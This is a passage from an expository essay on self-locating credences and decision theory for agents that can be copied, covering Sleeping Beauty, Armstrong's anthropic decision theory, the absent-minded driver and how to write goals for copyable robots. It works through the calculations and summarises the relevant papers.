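But suppose machine 1 stands by the door and takes one bit to find, while each of the others takes eight. On A, the addresses of the copies that see red contribute

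2^−1 + 98 × 2^−8 ≈ 0.88,

and on B they contribute 2^−1 = 0.5. The odds fall from 99 to 1 to less than 2 to 1. An observer who knew everything about the screens might find it odd that the position of a door affects how much the copies learn from them.

UDASSA has an advantage over indifference because it needs no list of equally likely possibilities, so it gives an answer even where there are infinitely many copies. A LessWrong page, *UDASSA*, calls the rule universal because its likelihood ratio to any other sampling rule has a bound that depends only on the other rule's complexity. In a small case like this one, though, the bound is too loose to settle the odds. The address lengths also depend on the choice of universal computer, and lengthening or shortening an address by one bit halves or doubles its weight.

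The rule also gives Joe no answer about his 99 copies, because it weights each present state separately and provides no way to trace one person from a state before copying to one afterwards. According to a wiki entry also called *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed the idea and Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011. By then, Dai had abandoned it for updateless decision theory.

### Beliefs about which computations run

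In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel try to remove the bridge. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. They then apply an operation called the bridge transform to derive which programs the world is running.

The basic idea is that the world runs a program if its physical state carries information about the program's output. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, a sheet of paper reads "1" if a program returns 1 and "2" if it returns 2. The paper then shows what the program returned, so the world counts as running the program. If the paper could look the same whatever the program returned, it is not evidence that the world runs the program.

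This test requires some uncertainty about the output. If a learner is already certain that 2 + 2 makes 4, every physical state is consistent with only that answer, so every world counts as running the sum. Kosoy and Appel therefore represent beliefs with sets of probability assignments, somewhat as Weatherson gave Al a range of credences. The agent locates itself by working out which inputs the world runs the agent's code on. A hypothesis can include no copies of the agent, one or many, without specifying where any of them is.

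As a result, the agent loses information about the number of copies. Under both Theory A and Theory B, its code runs on "red" and on "blue", so the same computations are realised. A reply under the post uses a similar case with a red room and a green room, and explains that it matters only that the agent sees red, not where the copy is when it does.

For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel suggest a goal that depends on the best-off copy. The policy "bet on A after red and on B after blue" produces at least one winner whichever theory is true, and so does the opposite policy. An agent with this goal would therefore have no reason to prefer the policy that wins for 99 copies over the one that wins for a single copy. Kosoy and Appel call this goal somewhat arbitrary, and a goal defined over the physical world could perhaps depend on the number of machines.

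Kosoy and Appel consider another consequence much harder to avoid: the *monotonicity principle*, which requires that running more computations never makes an outcome worse. A selfish agent must then treat death as the worst possible outcome and can never object to an extra copy of itself, even one in terrible pain. Kosoy and Appel find this strange, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. The responses they suggest range from saying that humans are imperfect physicalists to accepting the principle. According to a later note in the post, there seem to be ways to avoid it.

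The theory is also unfinished. Kosoy and Appel prove that it agrees with the ordinary framework in suitable cases where an agent is separate from its environment. But when they published the post, they hadn't shown that their agent learns faster than one with bridges, and faster learning was much of the motivation for removing bridges.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains why one AIXI may be unable to model another. AIXI is optimal for a broad class of environments, roughly those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself isn't in that class, so a world with another AIXI may not match any of the first one's hypotheses. Copying an AIXI creates such a world if the copies can affect each other's inputs, and the usual optimality guarantees then no longer apply.

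AIXI also treats its own actions differently from its inputs, predicting only the inputs. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant called joint AIXI, which uses the universal distribution to predict both, as though the same rules generated them. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. The paper reports some positive results as well as negative ones.

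Jointly predicting actions and inputs could in principle help a copied agent. If machine 1 can see what machine 2 does, a joint model can represent that the two machines' actions match. But "the next input" remains just as ambiguous. Until their inputs differ, each copy can predict its next action without knowing which machine it is on, but one copy's next input may be a red screen and the other's a blue one.

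## Choosing one policy for all copies

Copies that start in the same state and receive the same input act alike. A designer can therefore choose one policy for all of them and work out its consequences before any copying takes place. The policy with the highest expected value before copying is the *ex ante optimal policy*. A program that follows this policy may not need a credence about which copy it is, but a copy that has such a credence and reasons from its own position may conclude that it should do something else.

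### One copy or two

An operator tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the operator starts one copy of a program, in Room 1. If it lands tails, the operator starts two copies, in Rooms 1 and 2. The rooms look the same, and every copy knows the procedure but not the result. How confident should a copy be that the coin landed heads?

This is a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga discussed in a 2000 paper. In the usual story, researchers wake a woman on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they use a drug to erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. The forgotten awakening corresponds to a second copy.

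*Halfers* answer 1/2. Heads had a probability of 1/2 before the toss, and at least one copy was certain to run either way, so a copy learns nothing about the coin from finding that it is running. *Thirders* answer 1/3. A copy might be in Room 1 after heads, in Room 1 after tails, or in Room 2 after tails. If the operator repeated the procedure many times, these three situations would occur equally often, and only one of them follows heads.

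Suppose the copy then reads "Room 1" on its wall. A thirder rules out Room 2, which leaves two equally likely situations, so its credence in heads becomes 1/2. A halfer who split its credence in tails evenly between the rooms had 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for being in Room 1 after tails. Keeping that ratio raises its credence in heads to 2/3, which is strange because a copy runs in Room 1 however the coin lands.

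*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) traces the deadlock to three intuitions that can't all be right: the answer is 1/2 before the copy reads the number, it is 1/2 afterwards, and the usual rule for updating credences applies. Repeating the experiment doesn't resolve the conflict, because copies that always guess "tails" are right in two thirds of their guesses but in only half of the trials. Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for such cases and instead asks what the copies should do.

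### The price of a coupon

Suppose each copy may buy a coupon that costs *x* points and pays 1 point if the coin landed tails. After tails, the copies buy two coupons or none. For a program with the total objective, the expected value of buying is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 1.5*x*.

This is positive when *x* is below 2/3. For a program with the average objective, it is

½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*,

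which is positive when *x* is below 1/2. A thirder and a halfer who each wanted a single coupon for themselves would stop buying at these same two prices. As with the red and blue screens, though, neither calculation uses a credence about the copy's location or a revised credence in heads.

A credence doesn't determine a decision by itself, which makes it hard to infer the correct credence from the decisions that turn out well. Conitzer examines this approach in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* A copy with the total objective could follow causal decision theory and consider only its own purchase, because its purchase doesn't cause the other copy's. Or it could follow evidential decision theory and treat its choice as a sign of what every copy does. The table gives the highest price it would pay in each case.

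| Credence in heads | Considers only its own purchase | Considers every copy's purchase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

Two of the combinations give a price of 2/3, which is best for the total. As Armstrong observes, a halfer who follows evidential decision theory generally acts like a thirder who follows causal decision theory, so an observer can't tell them apart by their behaviour. The other two combinations do badly. A thirder who considers every copy's purchase will buy at a price of 0.75, although the expected total is 1 − 1.125 = −0.125, because this thirder counts the second copy twice, once in the credence and once in the winnings. A halfer who considers only one purchase doesn't count the second copy at all, and so turns down coupons worth buying, those priced between 1/2 and 2/3.

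### Armstrong's principles

Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* derives the prices from principles about consistent choice. The first is that an agent can commit itself to a later decision if its later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. Before the toss, a program with the total objective can work out that its copies should buy below 2/3, and it can commit them to doing so because they will all share that goal. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for the average objective. Without this principle, an outsider could profit by selling the program something before the copying and buying it back for less afterwards.

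Sometimes there is no earlier program, as when the operator builds the copies from scratch. For this case, Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's history is irrelevant if the agents, choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same. He imagines giving Sleeping Beauty an extra drug that removes her memories from before the experiment, then offering to sell them back while she decides about the coupon. She has no reason to buy them, because they wouldn't change her decision. The principle is easy to accept for deterministic programs, since two machines in the same state will make the same choice even if only one had a predecessor.

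The average objective needs more care than the formula suggests, because a designer has to specify whom the average covers. Suppose it also includes *n* bystanders who buy nothing. Buying then adds 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + *n*) to the average after tails and subtracts *x*/(1 + *n*) after heads. The highest worthwhile price is

*x* = 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*),

which is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.57 with one, and about 0.66 with a hundred. A program with the average objective therefore acts more and more like one with the total objective as unaffected parties join the average.

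Averaging can also distort choices between equally likely events. Suppose events X and Y each have a probability of 1/2. If X happens, the operator will run 100 copies, and otherwise 10. Y is independent of X and the copying. The program may choose a coupon that gives one copy 1 point if X happens, or one that does the same for Y. The X coupon raises the expected average by ½ × 1/100 = 0.005. The Y coupon raises it by ½ × (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/10) = 0.0275, because it may give the point when there are only 10 copies. In Armstrong's own example, X is human survival. Choosing Y then resembles the fear behind the "doomsday argument", that our early place in human history is evidence that extinction is near. Armstrong regards the preference for Y as a quirk of averaging that gives no reason to think extinction is likely.

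### Selfish copies

Armstrong's first principle doesn't cover copies that each care only about themselves. "My points" means a different total for each copy, so they don't share preferences.

He also finds that selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Suppose a second fair coin decides which of the two machines runs after heads. A copy that is what Armstrong calls physically selfish cares only about its own machine. A psychologically selfish copy cares about its own machine when both are running, but after heads it cares about whichever copy exists, since that copy is exactly like it.

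| Outcome | Probability | Payoff if physically selfish | Payoff if psychologically selfish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads, this machine runs | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, the other machine runs | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both run | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected value | | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |
| Buy below | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Under his last principle, agents should make the same decision in two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. The psychologically selfish copy has the same payoffs as the average objective, so it should pay up to 1/2. The physically selfish copy's expected value is half that of the total objective at every price, so it should pay up to 2/3.

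Including the second row may seem odd, because a copy that is deciding knows that its own machine is running. For the physically selfish copy, the row adds nothing, and the remaining probabilities are in the ratio 1 to 2, which are the thirder's odds. For the psychologically selfish copy, including the row restores the halfer's odds. The two selfish copies act on different odds because "I" covers different machines in a world where only one of them runs. This fits Adlam's view that such credences reflect what an agent cares about, but it also means that pure self-interest does not settle which odds to use. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable goal, because an agent that could change its definition of selfishness would have a motive to do so.

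### Copies that are not quite identical

Exact copies can rely on deciding alike, but once they differ, one may buy while the other refuses. Armstrong extends the theory to such cases with a *linking*, a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Two exact copies that believe "we will decide alike" reason from the same premise and do decide alike. They also decide alike if they both believe "we will decide differently", so that linking is not self-confirming.

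An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected value given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

Suppose two copies serve the same cause, but each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 0.05 points more than it pays. If both assume they will decide alike, they will do so at prices below 2/3 or above about 0.72. Between those prices the assumption can fail, because a copy that places the extra value on the coupon might buy it, expecting the other to do the same, while the other refuses. Armstrong says that neither copy will buy in that range, so they will still decide alike, provided neither relies on that assumption.

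Two agents may have several self-confirming linkings to choose from. Armstrong points out that causal decision theory can be seen as accepting one of them, in which each agent acts as though the decisions were independent. Agents with different aims may also prefer different linkings, which turns the decision into a negotiation. The theory then needs a rule for dividing the gains, which Armstrong leaves open. He therefore claims only that the extension is useful, not that rationality requires it.

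### Updateless decision theory

Armstrong describes his theory as a special case of updateless decision theory. An updateless agent keeps its original probabilities for possible worlds, whatever it observes. It finds the complete policy with the highest expected value under those probabilities and does what that policy prescribes for the input it has received.

A single policy can also cover copies that see different things. Suppose a program is told that a fair coin will decide between two procedures. After tails, the operator shows it the result and asks it to give up 3 points. After heads, the operator gives it 5 points, but only if it would have given up the 3 points after tails. A policy of giving up the points has an expected value of ½ × 5 − ½ × 3 = +1, so an updateless program follows it. LessWrong users call this kind of case counterfactual mugging. A program that has seen tails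 and updated in the usual way refuses, because it would gain nothing in return for the 3 points.

One LessWrong commenter defends the updateless answer by arguing that an updateless agent is stable, since it has no reason to rewrite itself or to hide future evidence from itself. A designer who expects a program to modify its own code has good reason to want that stability. But the argument won't persuade someone who asks what the program should do now that the coin has landed, because that person already accepts that paying was the better plan.

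### The absent-minded driver

A copy may not endorse the ex ante optimal policy from its own position, although one would expect it to if that policy is best. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) presented an apparent example in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, where imperfect recall means that an agent may act several times without being able to tell the occasions apart.

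A driver in a bar is planning the trip home. Taking the first exit from the motorway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. Taking the second exit leads home, worth 4. Driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver won't remember passing the first exit when they reach the second.

An operator could set the same problem for a program by starting it on machine 1. If it prints "exit", the score is 0 and the run ends. If it prints "continue", the operator starts a fresh copy from the same saved state on machine 2, where "exit" scores 4 and "continue" scores 1. Piccione and Rubinstein mention a similar reading from the 1950s, in which the "driver" is an organisation whose agents all have the same interests and the same simple instructions.

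A fixed plan can't get the driver home. Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. The driver can do better by using a random device at each junction. If *p* is the probability of continuing, the expected value is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope of this curve, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the value is 4/3. Dai's post *The Absent-Minded Driver* gives the updateless solution as a few lines of code. A "world program" calls the agent's function once for each junction and calculates the payoff. The agent then chooses the function with the highest average payoff, without determining which junction the driver has reached. That function returns "exit" for a third of its random inputs.

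Now suppose a driver who plans always to continue sees an exit and asks which junction it is. The driver will pass both junctions, so it seems reasonable to give each a credence of 1/2. Exiting is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 from continuing. So the driver wants to abandon the plan, although reaching an exit was certain from the start and the driver's preferences haven't changed. But a driver who plans to exit at every junction must be at the first one and should therefore continue, which leads back to the original plan.

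Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. Let *α* be the driver's credence in being at the first junction. The value of adopting a probability *p* of continuing for the rest of the trip is

*α*(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − *α*)(4 − 3*p*).

Under the best plan, the driver reaches the second junction on two thirds of trips, so the first junction accounts for 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all visits. With *α* = 3/5, sticking to *p* = 2/3 is worth 1.6 and switching to *p* = 1/3 is worth 1.8, so the driver is tempted to exit at each junction with probability 2/3 instead of the planned 1/3.

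Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy that passes this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9 and exit with probability 5/9. But judged from the bar, that policy has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19, which is less than 4/3.

A comment under Dai's post tries to repair the calculation by letting the credence change with the policy. If *α* is always 1/(1 + *p*), the expected value at a junction becomes

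(8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*),

which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. The same comment explains why this is the wrong quantity to maximise. A trip that passes both junctions involves two decisions but pays only once, and the formula counts its payoff at each junction. With these payoffs, the top of the fraction is exactly twice the value of the plan, and the bottom is the average number of junctions per trip. The driver can therefore raise the figure by making trips with fewer junctions, even though that lowers the average payoff per trip.

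### Changing one act at a time

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a way for the driver to keep to the plan. The driver treats the present act as the only thing under review and assumes that on any other occasion the original plan will apply. Under the plan of continuing with probability 2/3, the credence in being at the first junction is 3/5, and the two acts compare as follows:

exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

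continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5.

They are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein credit discussions with Robert Aumann and Roger Myerson for help with this part of their paper. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) defend the same reasoning at the junction. They hold that the considerations at the planning stage differ from those at the junction, but that this creates no paradox or inconsistency.

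The agreement isn't a coincidence. For any plan *p*, the first junction has a credence of 1/(1 + *p*). Exiting is worth 4*p*/(1 + *p*) and continuing is worth (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*), so continuing is better by

(4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*).

The numerator of this fraction is the slope of 4*p* − 3*p*². Continuing once therefore looks better than exiting exactly when a slightly higher *p* would improve the plan. At the best plan the slope is zero, so continuing and exiting look equally good.

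Whether an agent keeps to the plan can depend on the credence it uses. A halfer gives each complete trip its ordinary probability and divides it equally among the junctions on that trip, which puts the first junction at 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so a halfer who varies only the present act will depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein also show how such a halfer can lose money in a case structured like Sleeping Beauty. On each awakening, somebody offers the halfer a bet that wins $1.10 after heads and loses $1 after tails. The bet looks favourable to someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2, but after tails the halfer wakes twice and loses $2, so accepting it each time costs 45 cents on average.

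The solution has two limitations. First, the driver needs a random device. Without one, a driver who plans to continue will want to exit, and one who plans to exit will want to continue, so neither plan is stable. Second, exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5 at the junction, so the driver has no reason there to continue with a probability of 2/3 rather than, say, 1/2, and has to take that figure from the plan made in the bar.

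The trip is worth 4/3 in the bar and 8/5 at the junction, but this difference need not be a sign of error. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann and colleagues, explains that an absent-minded person's probabilities can change without any new information. In its example, a car exits with probability 1/2 at each junction it reaches, so at the start the probability that it will exit at the first junction is 1/2. A forgetful passenger who sees a junction has a credence of 2/3 that it is the first, and therefore only 1/3 that the car will exit at the first junction. The passenger makes no decisions, so the change can't come from a faulty method of choosing.

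Piccione and Rubinstein are less sure that the problem is resolved. They see some appeal in assuming that the driver's choice on the other occasion is fixed, and some in assuming that it will match the present one, but they think neither assumption holds in every case. They do say that committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour. They suggest that the usual theory of expected value may not apply at the junction, because it requires states of the world that don't depend on the agent's act. Whether the driver is at the second junction depends on what the driver did at the first.

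### When the best policy is stable

Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of the result for every problem with imperfect recall and a finite number of steps. If the agent's credences match how often it visits each situation, an optimal policy gives it no reason to change a single act. Taylor's post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) reaches a similar result in another setting. "UDT" and "CDT" stand for updateless and causal decision theory, and "SIA" is the rule that gives thirder credences. A memoryless Cartesian environment has a set of states, some of which may produce the same observation. The agent sees only the present observation, chooses an act, and moves to another state. The expected number of steps must be finite.

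Taylor's proof follows the pattern of the driver's case:

1. Take a policy and one observation, and make one act slightly more likely after that observation and another slightly less likely.
2. The change in the policy's expected value is the gain from a single switch in each state, multiplied by the expected number of visits to that state.
3. Thirder credences are proportional to the number of visits, so this sum is proportional to the gain that a causal reasoner calculates on seeing the observation.
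4. If the causal reasoner would gain by switching, the small change improves the policy, so the policy wasn't optimal.

The result applies to predictors that forecast by running the agent's program. In the counterfactual mugging case, suppose that after heads the operator runs a copy of the program, tells it that the coin landed tails, and asks for 3 points to see whether it would pay. A program that is asked to pay then can't tell whether it is the real payer or the test copy. If it has a credence of 1/2 in each and its goal counts the original program's points, paying is worth +1. Causal and updateless reasoning now agree, but only because this version of the case includes a second copy.

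A stable policy may still be a poor one. Suppose two copies each print "left" or "right". They score 10 in total if both print "left", 6 if both print "right", and 0 if they differ. If the policy is "right", a copy that considers changing only its own output expects the total to fall from 6 to 0, so it prints "right". Raising the total to 10 would require both copies to switch. A causal reasoner would keep the best policy if it already had it, but might never reach it from a worse one.

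Evidential decision theory avoids this problem because it considers changing both outputs at once. In a comment under Taylor's post, one reader shows that it supports the best policy when combined with halfer credences. A halfer divides the probability of each course of events among the occasions within it. The evidential reasoner considers changing the act on all those occasions together and adds the parts back up, so the division cancels out. For the absent-minded driver, the expected payoff at the junction is therefore 4*p* − 3*p*², the same as in the bar. When another participant asked whether splitting and recombining the probabilities had any significance, the first replied that it was needed to have a version of evidential decision theory at all, but was nonsense from a purely mathematical point of view. This reply weakens the case for using the calculation to decide where the agent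 should think it is.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, restate and reprove results by Oesterheld and Conitzer that put the three standards in order. Every ex ante optimal policy is stable for an evidential halfer, and every policy that is stable for an evidential halfer is stable for a causal thirder. Neither statement holds in reverse. In their example, an agent chooses left, centre or right with probabilities *l*, *c* and *r* whenever it is in one kind of situation, and chooses X with probability *q*, or else Y, in another. The expected value is

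5*lrq* + *r*(1 − *q*).

Always choosing centre is worth 0. It is still stable for a causal thirder, because the prize of 5 requires one "left" and one "right", and changing a single act can't produce both. Always choosing right and then Y is worth 1. This policy is stable even for an evidential halfer, who changes every act within one kind of situation but keeps acts in the other kind fixed. The best policy is to choose left and right equally often, then X, which is worth 5/4.

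The agreement also depends on which choices the evidential reasoner treats as correlated. The proof links only the choices of copies with the same observation. But two copies that see different colours and face otherwise identical problems could each treat their own choice as evidence about the other's. The commenter reports that Conitzer found a case in which the result fails when an agent considers such correlations.

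### Causal reasoning about predictors

Most predictors and similar agents don't run an exact copy of anyone. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether a causal reasoner could still reach the best policy by believing it might be a simulation.

In Newcomb's problem, let the large box hold $1,000,000 or nothing, depending on the prediction, and the small one $1,000. A causal reasoner normally takes both, because the contents are already fixed. But suppose the reasoner has a credence of 1/2 in being a simulation that the predictor is using to decide whether to fill the box. Leaving the small box is then better by

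½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, the reasoner can imagine that it tosses a coin. After tails, it simulates the reasoner, and after heads, it decides at random whether to fill the large box. The case then has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, with one decision after heads and two after tails. A thirder has a credence of 1/3 in being the simulation, and a halfer has a credence of 1/4. Either credence is more than enough to justify leaving the small box.

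Other kinds of dependence take more ingenuity. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the police hold a prisoner called Dorothea and her twin Theodora, and each can cooperate with the other or betray her. Theodora makes the choice twice, with no memory of the first occasion. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

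1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

Dorothea can get exactly this formula by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her, sees what the majority do, and does the same with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. The two occasions involve six simulations in total, so Dorothea should have credence 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is a simulation.

The story contains one Dorothea and no simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might reasonably identify with anything that is bound to act as it does, whatever it is made of. But the figure of 1/7 comes from the shape of a curve, and no count of minds or machines supports it. Someone who wants self-locating credences to describe where an agent might be will see this as a serious drawback of making causal decision theory agree with the best plan in this way.

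More complicated dependence is also harder to model with simulations. An exact model exists only if the formula for the dependence is a polynomial of a particular kind. For any continuous dependence, Cooper and colleagues can construct a series of models that get increasingly close to it, and some policies that are stable in those models approach the best ones. If the dependence also has a slope everywhere, they can assign credences that reflect the slope at the agent's present policy. Every ex ante optimal policy is then stable, but the agent's beliefs about how many simulations there are may change with the policy it adopts.

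Some dependences are discontinuous. For example, a predictor might fill the large box only for players whose probability of leaving the small box passes a fixed threshold. According to Cooper and colleagues, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make causal decision theory compatible with the best policy in every discontinuous case. Their results also require acts at different times to be statistically independent once the policies are fixed, and the researchers show that this condition can't be dropped.

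### How hard it is to find the best policy

One line of calculus gives the driver's best policy, but larger problems can be far harder. A single agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise, and a computer can find its best policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. With imperfect recall, Tewolde and colleagues show that even deciding whether some policy reaches a given expected value is NP-hard, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large class of problems where none is known. The problem is still NP-hard when the agent acts at most three times and can't tell any of its decisions apart. Under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method can get arbitrarily close to the best value in every case.

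The expected value is a polynomial in the probabilities of the acts, as 4*p* − 3*p*² is for the driver, and any polynomial can be turned into a problem of this kind. Polynomials can have many separate peaks, and it may be hard to tell which is the highest.

A policy is stable for a causal thirder when no small change in its probabilities brings a first-order improvement. A program can therefore look for a stable policy by starting with any policy and repeatedly adjusting it in the direction that improves it most. This is probably easier than finding the best policy, though Tewolde and colleagues give evidence that no method is fast in every case. The search may also stop at a poor policy, as with the copies that both print "right". Deciding whether any stable policy reaches a given value is also NP-hard.

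These results cover the worst cases, and a designer with a handful of copies can often work out the best policy directly. The results matter more for programs that run in many places at once. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends content on many people's phones, where the copies can't communicate during the day. The copies should show different things to learn as much as possible about what users like. Since they all run the same policy, they have to randomise to do this.

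### Who shares the policy

Calculations of this kind assume that the agent knows where else its policy is running. Dai stipulates this by writing two calls to the agent's function into the world program. The approach may seem only to replace the question "Which of these am I?" with "Which of these are like me?"

The new question is easier in one respect, because an observer can ask it too. Whether the machine in Room 2 runs the same program is an ordinary fact about that machine, and a copy can be unsure of it in the ordinary way. Suppose that after tails there is only a probability *s* that the second machine runs the program, and that otherwise it runs one that never buys coupons. With the total objective, buying is worth

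½ × (1 + *s*)(1 − *x*) − ½ × *x*,

so the highest worthwhile price is (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s*). This is 2/3 if the second machine certainly runs the program, 0.6 if the chances are even, and 1/2 if it certainly doesn't. The copy needs evidence about machines to set *s*, but no credence about which machine it is.

Programs that contain different code but usually give the same answers are a harder case, because comparing their code may not settle whether one would have changed its answer if the other had. Cooper and colleagues take this dependence between answers as given and describe it as subjective. Armstrong's linkings settle the question in some cases, but agents with more than one self-confirming linking available still need a way to choose the same one.

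If a designer edits a program before it is copied exactly, the edit causes every copy to act differently, so even a strict causal decision theorist can add up the effects across all the copies. A copy that is already running can't cause the others to act differently. It can only follow the policy in its memory or depart from it, knowing that any exact copy with the same input will depart from it too.

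## Writing the goal of an agent that may be copied

Nobody can work out the best policy for a group of copies without knowing what the copies are meant to achieve. The machinery for copying doesn't settle this: a process can fork, as Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, observes, but the concept of a process has no semantics for goals. For the robot with the register H, the candidates so far are the own-copy, total and average objectives. A designer can compare them by asking three questions:

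1. Does the agent choose the same way before and after copying?
2. Can it raise its score merely by copying itself?
3. Do its copies work against each other?

### Agreement before and after copying

A robot with the own-copy objective does badly here, as the torture button example showed. A reply under Dai's forum post *Where do selfish values come from?* gives a milder example. An agent is about to be copied, and one copy will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. If the agent gives each successor half the weight, then before the copying it values the first option at ½ and the second at 1, so it prefers that the chooser give the 2 units to the other copy. But the chooser counts only its own pleasure, so it values the options at 1 and 0 and takes the 1 unit.

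Copies with the total or average objective stick to the plan as long as they keep counting the same registers. For the torture button, counting everyone descended from the last state before the copying was enough. That definition fails if someone copies the robot again. Suppose the first copying produces X and Y, and an operator later copies Y, producing Y1 and Y2. X still counts all three registers, but Y1's last state before copying is now Y's, so Y1 counts only its own register and Y2's. Y1 would take 5 points from X to gain 1 for Y2, although Y would have refused just before the second copying.

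The designer can prevent this by naming a fixed ancestor, such as the program as launched, and counting every machine descended from it. But a shared goal removes only one source of disagreement. The absent-minded driver's goal never changes, yet under some combinations of credence and decision rule, the driver would still prefer to depart from the plan.

### Whether copying pays

Suppose H is 10 and copying costs *c* points, which the robot pays beforehand. Each copy then starts with 10 − *c*. A robot with the total objective will copy itself whenever

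2(10 − *c*) > 10,

which means whenever *c* is below 5. A robot with the average objective compares 10 − *c* with 10 and refuses at any positive cost. So does a robot with the own-copy objective, whether it splits its weight between the successors or follows one machine.

The total-objective robot will make more than one copy. If every machine copies itself repeatedly, and each round lowers every machine's score by 1 point, four rounds produce 16 machines with 6 points each, for a total of 96. Eight rounds produce 256 machines with 2 points each, for a total of 512. A ninth round leaves the total unchanged, and a tenth reduces it to zero. The robot gives up most of each machine's points to have many more machines. Derek Parfit called a similar result about human populations the repugnant conclusion.

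The number of points the robot will sacrifice also depends on where the designer put zero. Adding 20 to every register doesn't change its choices if the number of copies is fixed. But if H starts at 30, the robot will sacrifice up to 15 points to copy itself. If H starts at −10, it will sacrifice points to avoid being copied, and would rather delete itself, because the sum of no registers is 0.

The trouble arises partly because copying a register duplicates a record of past success without achieving anything new. To avoid this, the designer could count pre-copying points only once. If each machine will go on to earn *g* points, copying then gives 10 − *c* + 2*g* instead of 10 + *g*. Copying is worthwhile only if *g* exceeds *c*, much like hiring another worker. Some double counting remains if several copies score the same event. If every robot that sees a door open gains 6 points, ten copies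 in front of one door gain 60 points when it opens.

Averaging avoids this inflation but gives bad advice about copies that are doing poorly. Suppose one copy has 10 points and another has 2. The mean is 6, and deleting the second copy raises it to 10. A robot with the average objective would approve, even if the deletion cost the surviving copy 3 points. The copy with 2 points would approve as well, because it has the same goal. In general, deleting a copy with *h* points from a group of *n* with mean *m* raises the mean by

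(*m* − *h*)/(*n* − 1),

so the robots would keep deleting the worst-off copy until all the remaining scores were equal. They would also create badly off copies in some circumstances. If the only machine has −20 points, adding one with −10 raises the mean to −15.

Counting deleted copies as 0 in the average prevents the first deletion, because it would lower the mean from 6 to 5. It doesn't protect a copy with −4 points, because deleting that copy raises the mean from 3 to 5. The total objective doesn't protect it either, because the deletion raises the total from 6 to 10. A designer who would rather have the machines help that copy, or who thinks deleting it is wrong, has to write this into the goal separately.

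### Copies in competition

Suppose two copies want the same job, which is worth 6 points. If neither interferes, each has an even chance of getting it. A copy can give up 2 points to jam the other's radio. If only one copy jams, it gets the job, and if both jam, the chances are even again. Under the own-copy objective, jamming raises a copy's expected score from 3 to 4 if the other copy doesn't jam, and from 0 to 1 if it does. Both copies therefore jam, and each has an expected score of 1 instead of 3. Copies with the total or average objective don't jam, though they still need something like coin flips to avoid both starting the job.

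Changing the own-copy robots' decision rule might make them cooperate even if their goal stays the same. *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, 2019) describes two self-driving cars of the same make that meet on the road. Each does better by driving aggressively, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both drove defensively. Since they run the same algorithm, each car arguably should drive defensively even for selfish reasons. Functional decision theory supports this reasoning because it takes into account the logical dependence between the cars' choices.

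However, Conitzer finds another recommendation of functional decision theory unacceptable. A perfect predictor will pay an agent $100 if it expects that the agent would otherwise do something disastrous to everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. The agent learns about the game only after the predictor has decided not to pay. According to Conitzer, the theory tells the agent to carry out the disaster anyway. A designer who wants the cars to cooperate can avoid this commitment by giving them a shared goal, which also works after the cars' programs have diverged and one car's choice is no longer reliable evidence about the other's.

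### Rewriting an own-copy goal

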